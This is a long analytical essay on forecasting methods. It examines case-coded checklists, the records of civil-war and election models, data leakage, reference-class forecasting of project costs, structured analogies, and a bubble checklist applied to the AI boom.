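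Forecasts based on demography have an unusual advantage, because the number of 25-year-olds in 2020 was almost fixed by 2007. That year, Richard Cincotta and a colleague at the US National Intelligence Council used a simple statistical model and United Nations population projections to forecast which countries would gain or lose high levels of democracy between 2010 and 2020. Cincotta (2021) scored the forecasts himself and judged that they did surprisingly well overall but predicted too much liberalization in a decade when democracy was mostly declining. This looks like the problem with the heart-surgery model, which still ranked patients well after the general level of risk had changed.

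### Significant factors that forecast poorly

Unlike Goldstone's team, which set out to forecast, the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler and the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin built the two best-known statistical models of civil war to explain it. People used these models to guide policy anyway, including at the World Bank, according to slides by the sociologist Alex Kindel (*Prediction and cross validation*, 2016). Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) objected in *The perils of policy by p-value* that large studies of conflict had produced many statistically significant results but little accurate guidance about where conflict would start.

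A factor can be statistically significant and still predict poorly. Suppose that half of 6,000 country-years are in mountainous countries, and that 70 civil wars began there and 40 in the flat ones. A gap that large would arise by chance only about four times in a thousand, so the factor is highly significant. But the risk is 2.3 percent in the mountainous countries and 1.3 percent in the flat ones, and the c-statistic is only 0.57, barely better than guessing. With thousands of observations, even a small difference between two low risks can be significant, though it helps a forecaster very little.

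The Fearon–Laitin model has scored lower on harder tests. Kindel cross-validated it on four random parts of its data and got a c-statistic of 0.74 (and 0.81 for Collier and Hoeffler's). Random splitting is lenient because it can put Nigeria in 1985 in the fitting data and Nigeria in 1986 in the test data. *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) used the model, with its data ending in 1999, to forecast civil-war onsets from 2000 to 2009. The c-statistic fell to 0.65. In 2001, a year with only two onsets, it was 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

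Their results depend heavily on where the forecaster sets the alarm. With a threshold of 50 percent, the model found 2 of the 40 onsets and raised no false alarms. At 10 percent it found 15, with 245 false alarms, and at 5 percent it found 24, with 495. The 10 percent threshold happens to produce false alarms at nearly the same rate as the Task Force's top fifth, so the two can stand side by side:

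| | Task Force model, 1995–2004 | Fearon–Laitin model, 2000–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Country-years | 1,246 | 1,310 |
| Onsets | 21 | 40 |
| Onsets with a warning | 86% | 38% |
| Quiet country-years with a false alarm | 19% | 19% |
| Warnings followed by an onset | 7% | 6% |
| Likelihood ratio of a warning | 4.5 | 1.9 |

The comparison gives the Task Force an advantage. Its analysts updated the data and the weights every year and had already seen most of the decade when they chose their factors, while Ward and colleagues forecast up to ten years ahead from conditions in 1999. The outcomes differ too, since the Task Force also counted coups against democracies. But Goldstone and colleagues had run both models on the same 450 cases with the same two-year lead, and a gap remained. Their own model sorted 82 percent of the onsets correctly, and the Fearon–Laitin factors sorted 71 percent.

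Ward and colleagues also made the older model look somewhat worse than necessary. They raised each country's probability for every year it stayed at peace, so Nigeria's went from 15 percent in 2000 to 54 percent in 2004. The 54 percent is the chance of a war beginning by 2004, which is much higher than the chance of one beginning in 2004. Added up over all countries and years, these probabilities imply 81 onsets, twice as many as occurred. Without the yearly increase they would imply about 19, half as many as occurred. The Brier score was 0.03, about what a forecaster would have got by giving every country the 3 percent average every year.

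None of this refutes Fearon and Laitin, who were explaining past wars. In 2012 Jacqueline Stevens cited their article in *The New York Times* as evidence that political scientists forecast badly. Ward and colleagues called this criticism wildly off the mark because the article was not meant to forecast. They recommend more forecasting, and they built a second model that uses monthly data to forecast six months ahead. They report that its forecasts are about as accurate as its fit to past data.

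### When the answers leak into the test

Around this time, some other researchers using machine learning reported near-perfect predictions of civil war. Kapoor and Narayanan checked these results in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023). They found 124 papers and kept the 12 that predicted civil war, tested the predictions on separate data and shared their complete code. Four had errors, the same four that claimed complex machine learning was better than logistic regression, the standard older method. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three of the four papers. In the other, the gap between the c-statistics shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

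The errors were all forms of data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the model beforehand. Three of the papers introduced leakage when filling gaps in the data. A researcher can estimate a country's missing 1995 income from the other entries, but doing this for the whole data set at once uses the test years to fill in the training years and vice versa. The fourth paper included factors that were stand-ins for the outcome. Leakage affected the simple models as well, but the complex ones gained more from it because they are better at picking up false patterns.

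Small test sets caused a separate problem. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One of them reported a c-statistic of 0.85 from a test set with only 11 civil-war onsets. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95 percent interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that figure, and the model's lead over the other models could easily have been due to chance.

By May 2024, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* listed 648 papers affected by leakage, across 30 fields. People who make checklists seldom use machine learning, but they can cause the same problem by letting known outcomes influence their choices. Kapoor and Narayanan's catalog of errors includes using the test cases to choose factors, and using a factor that nobody could legitimately have known at the time. Choosing conditions after studying the busts is the first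 error, and the coding of Lindbergh's flight comes close to the second.

### Thirteen keys to the White House

A checklist with one point for each factor and a cut-off has been used publicly to forecast American presidential elections since the early 1980s. The historian Allan Lichtman devised this checklist, the Keys to the White House, with Vladimir Keilis-Borok, a Russian geophysicist who looked for patterns that precede earthquakes. They studied the elections from 1860 to 1980 and wrote thirteen true-or-false statements, worded so that "true" favors the party in power. Some are matters of record, such as whether the sitting president is running or the economy is in recession. Others require judgment, such as whether a candidate is charismatic or a scandal is major. If six or more are false, the forecast is that the party in power will lose.

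The two men chose both the statements and the cut-off knowing the results of those 31 elections, so the finished rule's fit to the popular vote in all of them is less impressive than it sounds. The forecasts made since then deserve more attention. Lichtman called the 1984 election for Ronald Reagan in 1982, and has made a forecast for every election up to 2024.

The number of elections Lichtman got right depends on whether he was forecasting the popular vote or the winner of the presidency. In 2000 he named Al Gore, who won the popular vote but lost the presidency, and Lichtman counted this as a success because the keys predicted the popular vote. In 2016 he named Donald Trump, who won the presidency but lost the popular vote. Lichtman counted this as a success too, saying he had by then switched to forecasting the winner. Lars Emerson and Michael Lovito, two journalists at *The Postrider*,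 pointed to his own writing from 2016, which still described the keys as a forecast of the popular vote. Lichtman rejects their account, and he also says Gore rightfully won Florida in 2000. In 2024 he named Kamala Harris, who lost both the popular vote and the presidency.

So Lichtman was right in ten of eleven elections by his own count, and in nine by any consistent standard. Coin tosses would get at least nine right about 3 percent of the time, but they are a weak comparison, since few people in October 1984 doubted that Reagan would win. The final national polls are a better comparison. By most polling averages, the leader on the eve of the election won the popular vote nine times out of eleven, losing it in 2000 and 2024. Lichtman's calls usually came months earlier, which counts in their favor, although the easy elections were also easy to call months earlier.

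The miss in 2024 also showed how much the forecast depends on who codes the keys. When Lichtman announced his forecast that September, he counted three keys against the Democrats and left two on foreign policy open, so at most five could go against them, one short of the six that predict defeat. The poll analyst Nate Silver went through the same thirteen keys that month and found at least seven in Trump's favor, which implied the opposite forecast.

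### Companies chosen for their success

Business books have produced the most widely read checklists and some of those with the poorest forecasting records. For *Good to Great* (2001), Jim Collins and a research team searched 1,435 large American companies and found eleven whose shares had done no better than the market for fifteen years and then at least three times as well for the next fifteen. The team compared each with a similar company that had not improved in this way and listed what set the eleven apart, including modest but determined leaders, disciplined people and a single clear idea of what the company could be best at.

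Two of the eleven companies failed within a decade. In 2008, the electronics chain Circuit City went bankrupt and the government took control of the mortgage company Fannie Mae. That same year, the business scholars Bruce Resnick and Timothy Smunt reported that only one of the eleven stocks was still beating the market by Collins's measure, and that none was after they adjusted for risk.

Some decline was to be expected from the way the companies were selected. Only 11 of 1,435 were chosen, about one in 130, and a group picked for the most extreme results will include many that were partly lucky. Their luck doesn't continue, so the group's average falls even if every company goes on doing what it did before. The same thing happened to the companies in an earlier bestseller, *In Search of Excellence* (1982). The investment analyst Michelle Clayman found that they barely beat the market over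 the early 1980s, while a group chosen for its poor scores on the same financial measures beat it by a wide margin.

The coding was also open to hindsight bias. Executives gave the *Good to Great* interviews, and journalists wrote many of the articles, when everybody knew which companies had succeeded. The management professor Phil Rosenzweig calls this the halo effect: people describe the boss of a thriving firm as focused and the same boss as stubborn once profits fall. Collins replied to critics that his book explained how companies had become great and never predicted that they would stay great. That is a fair defense of the book as history, but many managers bought it to learn how to make their own companies great.

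### Turchin's forecast for the 2010s

The most celebrated success is a 2010 forecast by Peter Turchin, a biologist who turned to studying historical cycles. In a short letter to *Nature*, he wrote that the next decade was likely to be a period of growing instability in the United States and western Europe. He used a Political Stress Indicator that Jack Goldstone, who later led the Task Force paper, had developed to study the revolutions of early modern Europe. The indicator multiplies three pressures: falling living standards among ordinary people, competition among too many would-be members of the elite, and strain on the state's finances. Turchin also relied on a pattern in American history. According to *Time*, data going back to 1780 show bouts of turmoil about every 50 years between 1870 and 1970, which pointed to another around 2020.

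The press returned to the forecast in 2020, amid the pandemic and the protests after the murder of George Floyd. Turchin (2020) writes on his blog that he had already teamed up that January with Andrey Korotayev, another theorist of the same school, to assess it. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, used an international archive of political events and found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased dramatically in the United States, Britain and the other large western European countries they studied.

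Turchin deserves credit for publishing a dated forecast of something that did happen, in a direction few people expected in 2010. It's harder to say how much credit his model deserves. His letter gave no probability, so we can't calculate a Brier score, and it didn't specify what level of unrest would have counted as a failure. Turchin and a colleague who shares his theory chose the measure of instability when the decade was nearly over.

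The assessment also has no control cases. Unrest rose in every country it covered, so a forecaster who predicted "protests will increase in rich countries" without any indicator would have done as well. The five or six western countries are also not separate tests, since the financial crisis and social media reached all of them at about the same time. A better test would be to take the indicator's 2010 value for many countries, including some where it was low or falling, and check whether those had less unrest. The three peaks (around 1870, 1920 and 1970) are very little evidence for a 50-year cycle, particularly because the peak expected around 1820 did not occur.

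### What the better records share

The Task Force model has the best record of these, even allowing for its later decline, partly because its makers compared each failure with cases that did not fail. AI forecasters can do the same, since plenty of past technologies attracted money without a crash, and Goldfarb and Kirsch have already collected some. Comparison cases are not enough without some guard against hindsight. Collins had a comparison company for every company on his list, but his team knew which of the two had done better.

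Anyone with a checklist for AI could publish a dated forecast today, with fixed coding rules and a definition of the outcome that a stranger could apply. Lichtman fixed his thirteen keys in advance but not his definition of the outcome, which led to most of the argument over his record. Naming an outside scorer in advance would avoid the problem with Turchin's forecast, which he helped assess himself.

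The hard part of testing a forecasting model is getting enough repeated outcomes. Goldstone and colleagues could check their model against 21 onsets in ten years, and Bowlsby and colleagues could later detect its decline because more onsets had occurred. Gildea's study found about 150 busts in three centuries, or one every two years. At that rate, testing a bust checklist against 21 new busts would take about 40 years. For outcomes such as a treaty on advanced AI or a war over it, the question could stop mattering before enough cases occurred.

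Regular refitting requires new outcomes. The Task Force analysts could update their weights each year because each year brought new evidence about which countries broke down. Someone with a checklist for the AI boom can update the codes every quarter, as borrowing rises or new companies sell shares, but has no new busts to use in checking whether seven points still indicate the same risk.

A partial way around this is to forecast smaller events that happen often, such as which listed AI companies will lose half their value within a year, or which AI bills will pass. Forecasts of AI progress also have some frequent results. Forecasting frequent events would show within a few years whether a checklist sorts cases at all. But these events tend to happen together. If the boom ended next year, most of the listed companies would fall in the same few weeks, and a forecaster who counted fifty falls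 as fifty separate successes would repeat Wallace's mistake with the pairs of countries in the world wars.

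## How reference-class forecasting works and how accurate it is

A checklist sorts a new case by its conditions and leaves the forecaster to find a base rate afterward. In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster starts with the base rate by collecting similar past cases and recording how they turned out, then assumes that the new case will probably turn out much as they did. People have used the method mostly to forecast the cost of railways, roads and buildings, where there are thousands of finished projects. Britain has required it for large public projects since 2003, so researchers have been able to check some of the results.

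### The inside view and the outside view

The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in 1979 that people making plans pay too little attention to how similar plans worked out, and that this may be the main source of error in forecasting. Kahneman later described two ways to forecast. A planner who takes the inside view studies the project's stages and likely obstacles, and adds up the expected time or cost of each part. A planner who takes the outside view ignores most of those details and looks at what happened to other projects of the same kind.

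*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story about a team that was writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ran from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

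The expert already knew the other teams' record but had not used it when making an estimate. In an experiment that Flyvbjerg also describes, new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84 percent of their peers. A second group first answered questions about their own entrance scores and those of their peers, and their average expectation was 20 percent lower. That was still too high, but simply reminding students of something they already knew had lowered it.

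Taking the outside view moves an estimate toward the class average and widens the range around it. For the curriculum team, that meant replacing 18 to 30 months with seven to ten years and a 40 percent chance of never finishing.

### Flyvbjerg's three steps

Flyvbjerg turned this advice into a procedure. The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new one. The forecaster then works out the distribution of outcomes in that class, such as the share of projects that ran over budget by 10, 20 or 50 percent, and places the new project in that distribution.

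Placing the project within its reference class takes judgment. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) describes this step as deciding whether the project is more or less risky than others in its class. But planners who have convinced themselves that their project is special will want to put it at the favorable end. The simplest protection is to give every project the class average unless there is good evidence for a different figure.

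Flyvbjerg had data to justify the correction. In his database, rail projects cost 45 percent more than forecast on average, bridges and tunnels 34 percent more, and roads 20 percent more. If poor data or crude models had caused the errors, some forecasts should have been too high and others too low, and the errors should have shrunk as methods improved. Instead, the forecasts were consistently too low and had not become more accurate in 70 years. He blames honest optimism and what he calls strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters understate costs to win approval.

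Reference-class forecasting was first used in practice in 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. According to Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), the planners had estimated a cost of £320 million, and the reference-class forecast raised this to £400 million to keep the risk of an overrun at 20 percent. In 2014 the city opened only part of its planned network, at a cost of £776 million against a budget of £545 million.

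### What the method adds to the price of a road

The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) gives the percentages that British planners add to their estimates. The Department for Transport has since replaced that edition, so the current figures may differ. The additions depend on the type of project and on how far planning has gone:

| Type of project | First business case | Outline business case | Full business case |
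|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 46% | 23% | 20% |
| Rail | 56% | 33% | 30% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 55% | 32% | 28% |
| Stations and terminals | 70% | 48% | 44% |
| IT systems | 69% | 50% | 42% |

The guidance gives the example of a road at the outline stage, which engineers estimate will cost £95 million before any allowance for risk. The planner multiplies this by 1.23 to get £117 million. If the road's benefits are worth £200 million, the ratio of benefits to costs falls from 2.1 to 1.7.

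The distribution of past overruns is more informative than the 23 percent average. Among past British roads, 70 percent had overruns of 30 percent or less, so a budget of £124 million (95 × 1.30) would leave a 30 percent risk of overspending. The planner can also work out the chance that the road is a better or worse investment than it looks. The benefit-cost ratio would reach 2 if the road cost £100 million, an overrun of about 5 percent, and some 23 percent of past roads had overruns that small or smaller. It would fall below 1.5 if the cost passed £133 million, an overrun of 40 percent, and about 26 percent of past roads had overruns at least that large.

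The percentages come from *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, a 2020 report by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects. Its reference classes contain 355 rail projects, 977 roads (202 of them British) and 5,303 IT systems. Overruns are distributed very differently across these classes, which the averages don't show. The median IT project came in on budget, but the average overrun was 42 percent because a minority of projects had very large overruns. A manager who adds 42 percent to an IT budget will therefore usually have far more money than the project needs, but occasionally far too little.

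The figures for early planning stages look less reliable than the rest. In every row of the table, whether the project is a road or a computer system, the figure for the first business case is 26 or 27 points higher than the figure for the full one. The consultants probably applied one general adjustment to all project types instead of measuring how early estimates went wrong for each.

Estimates also change as a reference class grows. Flyvbjerg's earlier rail data, from a class of 46 projects, implied that a planner should add 40 percent to a cost estimate to have an even chance of staying within budget. With 355 projects, the figure is 19 percent. On a £1 billion railway, the difference is £210 million.

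### How later projects turned out

Most tests of the method are retrospective. A researcher takes finished projects, works out what the method would have forecast from data available at the time, and compares that forecast with the actual cost. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, points out that such tests cover only projects that were approved and completed, so they can't show how the method performs when officials use it to make decisions. Park instead studied 39 large British transport projects approved after Britain adopted the method in 2003 and finished before 2019.

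These projects cost 5 percent more than their estimates on average. A study for the Treasury had found an average overrun of 38 percent for 50 earlier projects, but the two groups are not a close match, because many of the earlier projects had nothing to do with transport. Adding 31 percent to every estimate would turn an average overrun of 38 percent into one of 5 percent (1.38 ÷ 1.31 = 1.05) even if every project cost the same as before, so the smaller overrun does not mean that building became cheaper. The budgets became more realistic, which still matters to a government deciding what it can afford.

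Park's comparison with the United States is more convincing. British officials wanted estimates with a 50 percent chance of being high enough, and 24 of the 39 projects (62 percent) stayed within them. American officials, who used other methods, wanted a 70 percent chance, but only 36 of 68 projects (53 percent) stayed within budget. The British result is consistent with the target, because 24 or more successes would occur about one time in ten if the chance were 50 percent. If the American estimates had a 70 percent chance of being high enough, 36 or fewer successes would occur less than 1 percent of the time.

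Individual British projects remained very hard to predict. Their final costs ranged from 58 percent below the estimate to 176 percent above it. The standard deviation was 40 percentage points, compared with 27 for the American projects. Adding the same percentage to every road's estimate corrects the average but doesn't show which roads will have large overruns. Park's data also exclude projects that governments canceled and cost increases that came before a project's design was complete. The Department for Transport reported, based on rail research, that the additions and contingencies then in use gave reasonably accurate estimates, with costs rising 7 percent on average between planning stages.

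*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles. Most of the tests favor the method, at least for large construction projects. In a study of 420 Turkish public buildings, Bayram and Al-Jibouri found that the method gave the most accurate forecasts before design work began, but statistical models did better afterward, when more was known about each building.

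Batselier and Vanhoucke compared reference-class forecasting with two standard techniques: Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of random combinations of possible costs, and earned value management, which projects the final cost from spending so far. They tested the methods first on one construction project and then on a set of 23, and both times reference-class forecasting was more accurate, more stable and more useful at an early stage. But it was bound to be more stable, because it makes one forecast at the start and never revises it. In the single-project test, they tried four reference classes, from all construction down to office finishing work, and reference-class forecasting outperformed the other techniques only when the class closely resembled the project.

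The unfavorable results have various causes. Themsen followed one Danish public project worth several billion kroner and found that the method did not make its cost estimates more accurate. He argued that estimates are negotiated among people with interests to protect, and that it is naive to expect a correction applied within the same negotiations to remove the bias. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a government can adopt the method without getting its benefits. In Iceland, Fridgeirsson saw no pressing reason to adopt it for roads, since the existing forecasts were already good. A study of the cost of dismantling nine American nuclear plants gave mixed results, and the sample was probably too small to give clear ones.

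Jenkins and colleagues studied 57 dams financed by the World Bank and estimated that reference-class forecasting would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some that turned out to be worth building. Overall, it would not have improved the economic return on the World Bank's dams. Raising every cost estimate by the same percentage, even one that is correct on average, makes the weaker-looking projects fail the test, including some whose own estimates were accurate.

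Researchers disagree about whether the method works against deliberate understatement. Flyvbjerg thinks it is likely to work when forecasters are honest, but less likely when they are under political pressure to mislead. Kahneman told Park that it should help in both situations if an independent body does the checking. Cantarelli and colleagues cite several researchers who object that promoters who know officials will add 30 percent can start 30 percent lower. Park's British results suggest that this had not happened on a large scale by 2019.

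### Structured analogies

Forecasters of wars, strikes and hostile takeovers rarely have a database of several hundred similar cases. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong designed a version of the outside view for these situations, and Green describes the procedure in *Structured analogies in forecasting*. Experts read about a situation and list as many similar past cases as they can. They rate how similar each case is, then match its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the present case. An administrator, rather than the experts, turns these answers into a forecast.

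Leaving the last step to an administrator stops experts from overriding their own analogies, but the administrator still needs a rule for turning the ratings into a forecast. Suppose an expert on a labor dispute rates three earlier disputes 9, 6 and 5 for similarity. The first ended in a settlement and the other two in strikes. If the administrator uses the outcome of the most similar case, the forecast is a settlement. If the administrator adds up the ratings for each outcome, the forecast is a strike, by 11 to 9. Somebody has to choose the rule before seeing the experts' answers, because otherwise they could pick the rule that gives the forecast they want.

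Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested structured analogies on eight real conflicts by asking experts which of several decisions the parties had made. Experts using unaided judgment were right 32 percent of the time, compared with about 28 percent for random choice. Experts using structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time, and those who thought of two or more analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 percent of the time. Collaborating with other experts did not improve accuracy.

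The improvement from 32 to 46 percent is large, though more than half of the forecasts were still wrong. The 60 percent figure is weaker evidence for the method because the researchers selected that group by what its members knew. People with direct experience of a similar conflict might have done better than the others without any procedure. The study also covered only eight conflicts, so a few cases in which the obvious precedent happened to suggest the right outcome could account for much of the difference, however many experts took part.

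In a later study, 55 people with some relevant expertise forecast whether large projects would meet their objectives, and a simplified form of structured analogies was also more accurate than unaided judgment. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review for a think tank, reports that forecasters avoided the technique when given the choice because it was hard work. It also describes an easier way to get some of the benefit, which is to train people to look for comparison classes and base rates. Forecasters of world events who had received an hour of such training were 41 percent more accurate than random guessing, compared with 36 percent for untrained forecasters.

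Similarity ratings can also improve ordinary reference classes. Dan Lovallo and two colleagues weighted past cases by similarity instead of counting them all equally, and in their experiments this produced better forecasts than a regression. But similarity is a matter of opinion, so an analyst who already expects a crash is likely to rate past crashes as the most similar.

### One case, many classes

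Every use of the outside view depends on the choice of reference class. The logician John Venn noticed in the nineteenth century that any single thing has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, each of which may have a different base rate.

The forecast for a British bridge depends on which reference class the planner chooses. In the data from Oxford Global Projects, 117 bridges and tunnels around the world overran their cost estimates by an average of 28 percent, and the six British ones overran by an average of 60 percent. For a bridge estimated at £100 million, the forecast is £128 million using the worldwide average or £160 million using the British one. If the bridge is part of a new road, a planner might use the average for British roads, 20 percent, and forecast £120 million.

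The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics, but narrow classes often have too few cases for that. In Flyvbjerg's data, the overruns of bridges and tunnels have a standard deviation of 62 points. The average of *n* projects is typically off by about 62 ÷ √n, which is 25 points for six projects and 6 points for 117. The 32-point gap between the British and worldwide figures could easily be chance, but six bridges are too few to rule out a real difference.

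Oxford Global Projects does not use any class of fewer than 20 projects, so it applies the worldwide figure to British bridges. It had enough British road projects to test whether their cost overruns differed from those of the others. The difference was not significant in one statistical test (p = 0.08) but was in three others (p ≤ 0.001), and the consultants used a separate British class. An analyst who ran only the first test might have pooled British roads with the rest.

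Reichenbach's advice also fails when two narrow classes overlap and neither contains the other. "British bridges" and "bridges that take ten years to build" are both narrower than "bridges," and a bridge may be in both. Combining them gives an even narrower class, which may have only one member or none. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, Servranckx and colleagues found in 52 projects that matching on more properties made forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because fewer cases were left.

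In a 2007 paper, the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that a better theory of probability would not remove the problem of choosing a reference class. People who define probability as a long-run frequency have to say which cases they are counting, but those who define it as a reasonable degree of belief or a physical tendency face a version of the same question. His answer was to treat conditional probabilities as basic. A project has one chance of an overrun given that it is a bridge and another given that it is a British bridge, and neither is *the* chance of an overrun. This clarifies what the numbers mean, but a treasury that must set one budget still has to choose between them.

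The choice of reference class is much wider for technology booms, where the bust rate in Gildea's data was 75 or 19 percent depending on the class. People also disagree more about the right class for AI than for a bridge. A forecaster can report the rates for several defensible classes and show how much they differ. Fixing the classes before looking up their rates also keeps the forecaster from choosing the one with the most convenient answer.

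### When the pattern breaks

The outside view can fail even when the forecaster has the right history. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes errors by AI forecasting agents, most of them running on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model since superseded. One question asked whether the Council of the European Union would amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran again between October 15 and December 31, 2025. It had done so in February, April, July and September. The agent gave a 95 percent probability in each of two runs, but the Council passed no such amendment until March 2026.

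The September amendment was a comprehensive package timed to a legal deadline in mid-October. Once it passed, the reason for the earlier activity was gone. The agent found these facts and noted that the package might reduce the need for further action, but dismissed them, reasoning that a pause of several months would contradict the established pattern.

A forecast of 95 percent should be wrong one time in twenty, so a single miss doesn't prove much, but 95 percent was too high even for someone who knew nothing about the deadline. The three gaps between amendments in 2025 had each lasted two or three months. Laplace's rule for such short records is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 4 out of 5, or 80 percent. An 80 percent forecast would have had a squared error of 0.64 instead of 0.90. Knowing about the deadline should have lowered the forecast much further.

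FutureSearch gives two other examples. An agent gave a 25 percent chance that New York's 2025 mayoral election would draw 1.3 million ballots, because no such election had reached that figure since 2001. About 2.2 million people voted. Turnout in the primary had already matched that of recent general elections. In the other case, an agent gave an 85 percent chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8 percent, because it had just lost 6.5 percent in five days. A midterm election was six days away, and the peso rallied after it.

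FutureSearch chose these cases because the forecasts had failed, so they don't show how often agents make the mistake. It reports seeing the opposite error less often. The peso forecast is also a poor example of the outside view, because five days of trading are hardly a reference class. In the sanctions case, though, there was a specific reason to think the past rate no longer applied, not just a general feeling that this time was different. Under the British guidance, a promoter can likewise depart from the standard percentage, but must show evidence.

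Bayes' rule offers a more systematic way to make such corrections, using the reference class for the base rate. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a simulation by Bordley in which combining a reference class with a model of the project gave smaller errors than either alone. A checklist could adjust the base rate in the same way if its likelihood ratio had held up when tested on new cases.

### The three methods compared

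If a ninth technology were added to the eight invented ones, reference-class forecasting would put its chance of a bust at 50 percent, whatever its characteristics. The counting rule and the QCA recipe use those characteristics but don't produce a probability.

The methods also treat unusual cases differently. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, for example, so a reference class for estimating its cost has to contain other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Forecasters have to judge whether those projects are similar enough, because statistics on their overruns can't settle that.

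| | Case-coded checklist | Qualitative comparative analysis | Reference-class forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Past cases with and without the outcome, with codes for each condition | The same, plus cut-offs, a consistency threshold and assumptions about empty rows | Past cases and their outcomes, with no conditions except those that define the class |
| Output | A score, which becomes a probability only with a base rate and a likelihood ratio | Combinations of conditions that go with the outcome | A base rate, or a full range of outcomes with a probability for each part |
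| Cases needed | 15 to 20 per condition to fit weights; fewer with equal weights, but enough at each score to estimate a likelihood ratio | Usually 10 to 50, though Arel-Bundock's simulations with four conditions needed more than 70 to recover the whole model | At least 20 similar cases, and far more to judge rare disasters |
| What would show it wrong | Among new cases, high scorers have the outcome no more often than low scorers | New cases fit the combination but lack the outcome more often than its consistency allows | Over many forecasts, outcomes fall outside the stated range too often or too seldom |
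| A case unlike the rest | Gets a score like any other, which hides how unusual it is | Falls in an empty row, where there is either no prediction or one that depends on the analyst's assumptions | Goes into a broader or more distant class, whose base rate may not apply |

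## The bubble checklist and the AI boom

No database of technology bubbles is as large as the ones for roads and railways, so people forecasting how the AI boom will end rely on smaller collections, usually coded by hand. The best known is in *Bubbles and Crashes* (Goldfarb and Kirsch, 2019). In October 2025, Goldfarb scored AI on the book's bubble scale for WIRED and gave it 8 out of 8.

### From 58 innovations to one number

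Goldfarb and Kirsch took their 58 innovations from lists that economists had drawn up to study long waves of growth. Those economists weren't looking for manias, which guards against the worst kind of selection bias. But the lists favor inventions that turned out to matter, so they are less likely to include a technology that raised a lot of money and then failed. The sample may therefore understate how often investors lose everything.

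The two men say they did the coding themselves. They read newspapers from the time and later histories to judge how uncertain the profits looked and which stories investors were hearing. To code novice investors, they estimated how many households owned shares, listed changes that made buying easier, such as the stock ticker and online brokers, and calculated how many months an average worker needed to earn the price of an average share.

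These figures reflect the period more than the technology. The answers are similar for all innovations that reached the market in the 1920s, so part of the apparent effect of novices may be an effect of the decade. The same problem arises with AI, because almost anyone can buy shares today, and the answer would be much the same for a quantum computing company. Goldfarb and Kirsch also ask whether ordinary people could see what a product was for, which does vary between technologies. People could easily see the use of radio, while the Nipkow disk, an 1885 device that later made television possible, meant nothing to the public.

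The checklist has four factors and a scale from 0 to 8, which suggests that each factor gets 0, 1 or 2 points. If so, there are 81 possible codings, and only one adds up to 8. Lower totals are harder to interpret. Ten codings add up to 6, including one with full marks on three factors and none for pure-play firms. Goldfarb and Kirsch write that a bubble cannot form around a technology if investors have no pure-play shares to buy. That 6 should therefore mean almost no bubble risk, while other 6s could mean a high risk.

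### When the causes are part of the definition

Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a "bubble" only if novices and stories accompanied it. To see how much a checklist can gain from this rule, suppose that 40 technologies reach the stock market, that 20 of them have both novices and stories, and that neither novices nor stories affect prices.

| | Novices and stories both present | One or both missing |
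|---|---|---|
| Technologies | 20 | 20 |
| Prices boomed and then fell | 10 | 10 |
| Counts as a "bubble" | 10 | 0 |

Half of the technologies in each group went bust, so novices and stories don't help predict a fall in prices, and the pair's likelihood ratio for busts is 1. The ratio for bubbles is 3, since all ten bubbles had both factors and so did ten of the 30 other technologies. It is higher only because the definition of a bubble excludes the ten busts in the second column.

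Goldfarb and Kirsch's definition of a bubble also changes within their book. The introduction requires both novices and stories, but the first chapter requires only either an influx of inexperienced investors or compelling evidence of foolish arguments. Some episodes would therefore count as bubbles under the first chapter's definition but not the introduction's.

Goldfarb and Kirsch insist that none of their factors is necessary or sufficient, but much of their book's introduction suggests otherwise. They call uncertainty necessary for any boom and bust, and they say that a bubble is impossible without pure plays. Their definition of a bubble includes the other two factors, so all four are necessary. A technology that lacks one of them can therefore never count as a bubble that the checklist missed, however far its shares fall. Only false alarms, meaning technologies that scored high but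 had no bubble, can count against the checklist. Goldfarb and Kirsch did find some, which they discuss at the end of their fourth chapter.

Their account of the telephone shows the difficulty. In mid-1879 investors would pay only $50 for Bell shares with a face value of $100. Within months, after Bell settled its dispute with the telegraph company Western Union, the last shares in the offering sold for $600. Nobody had compiled an index of telephone shares for the 1880s, so Goldfarb and Kirsch built one from old Boston newspapers. The price rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, fell to $150 by the summer of 1884, and later recovered to between $200 and $230.

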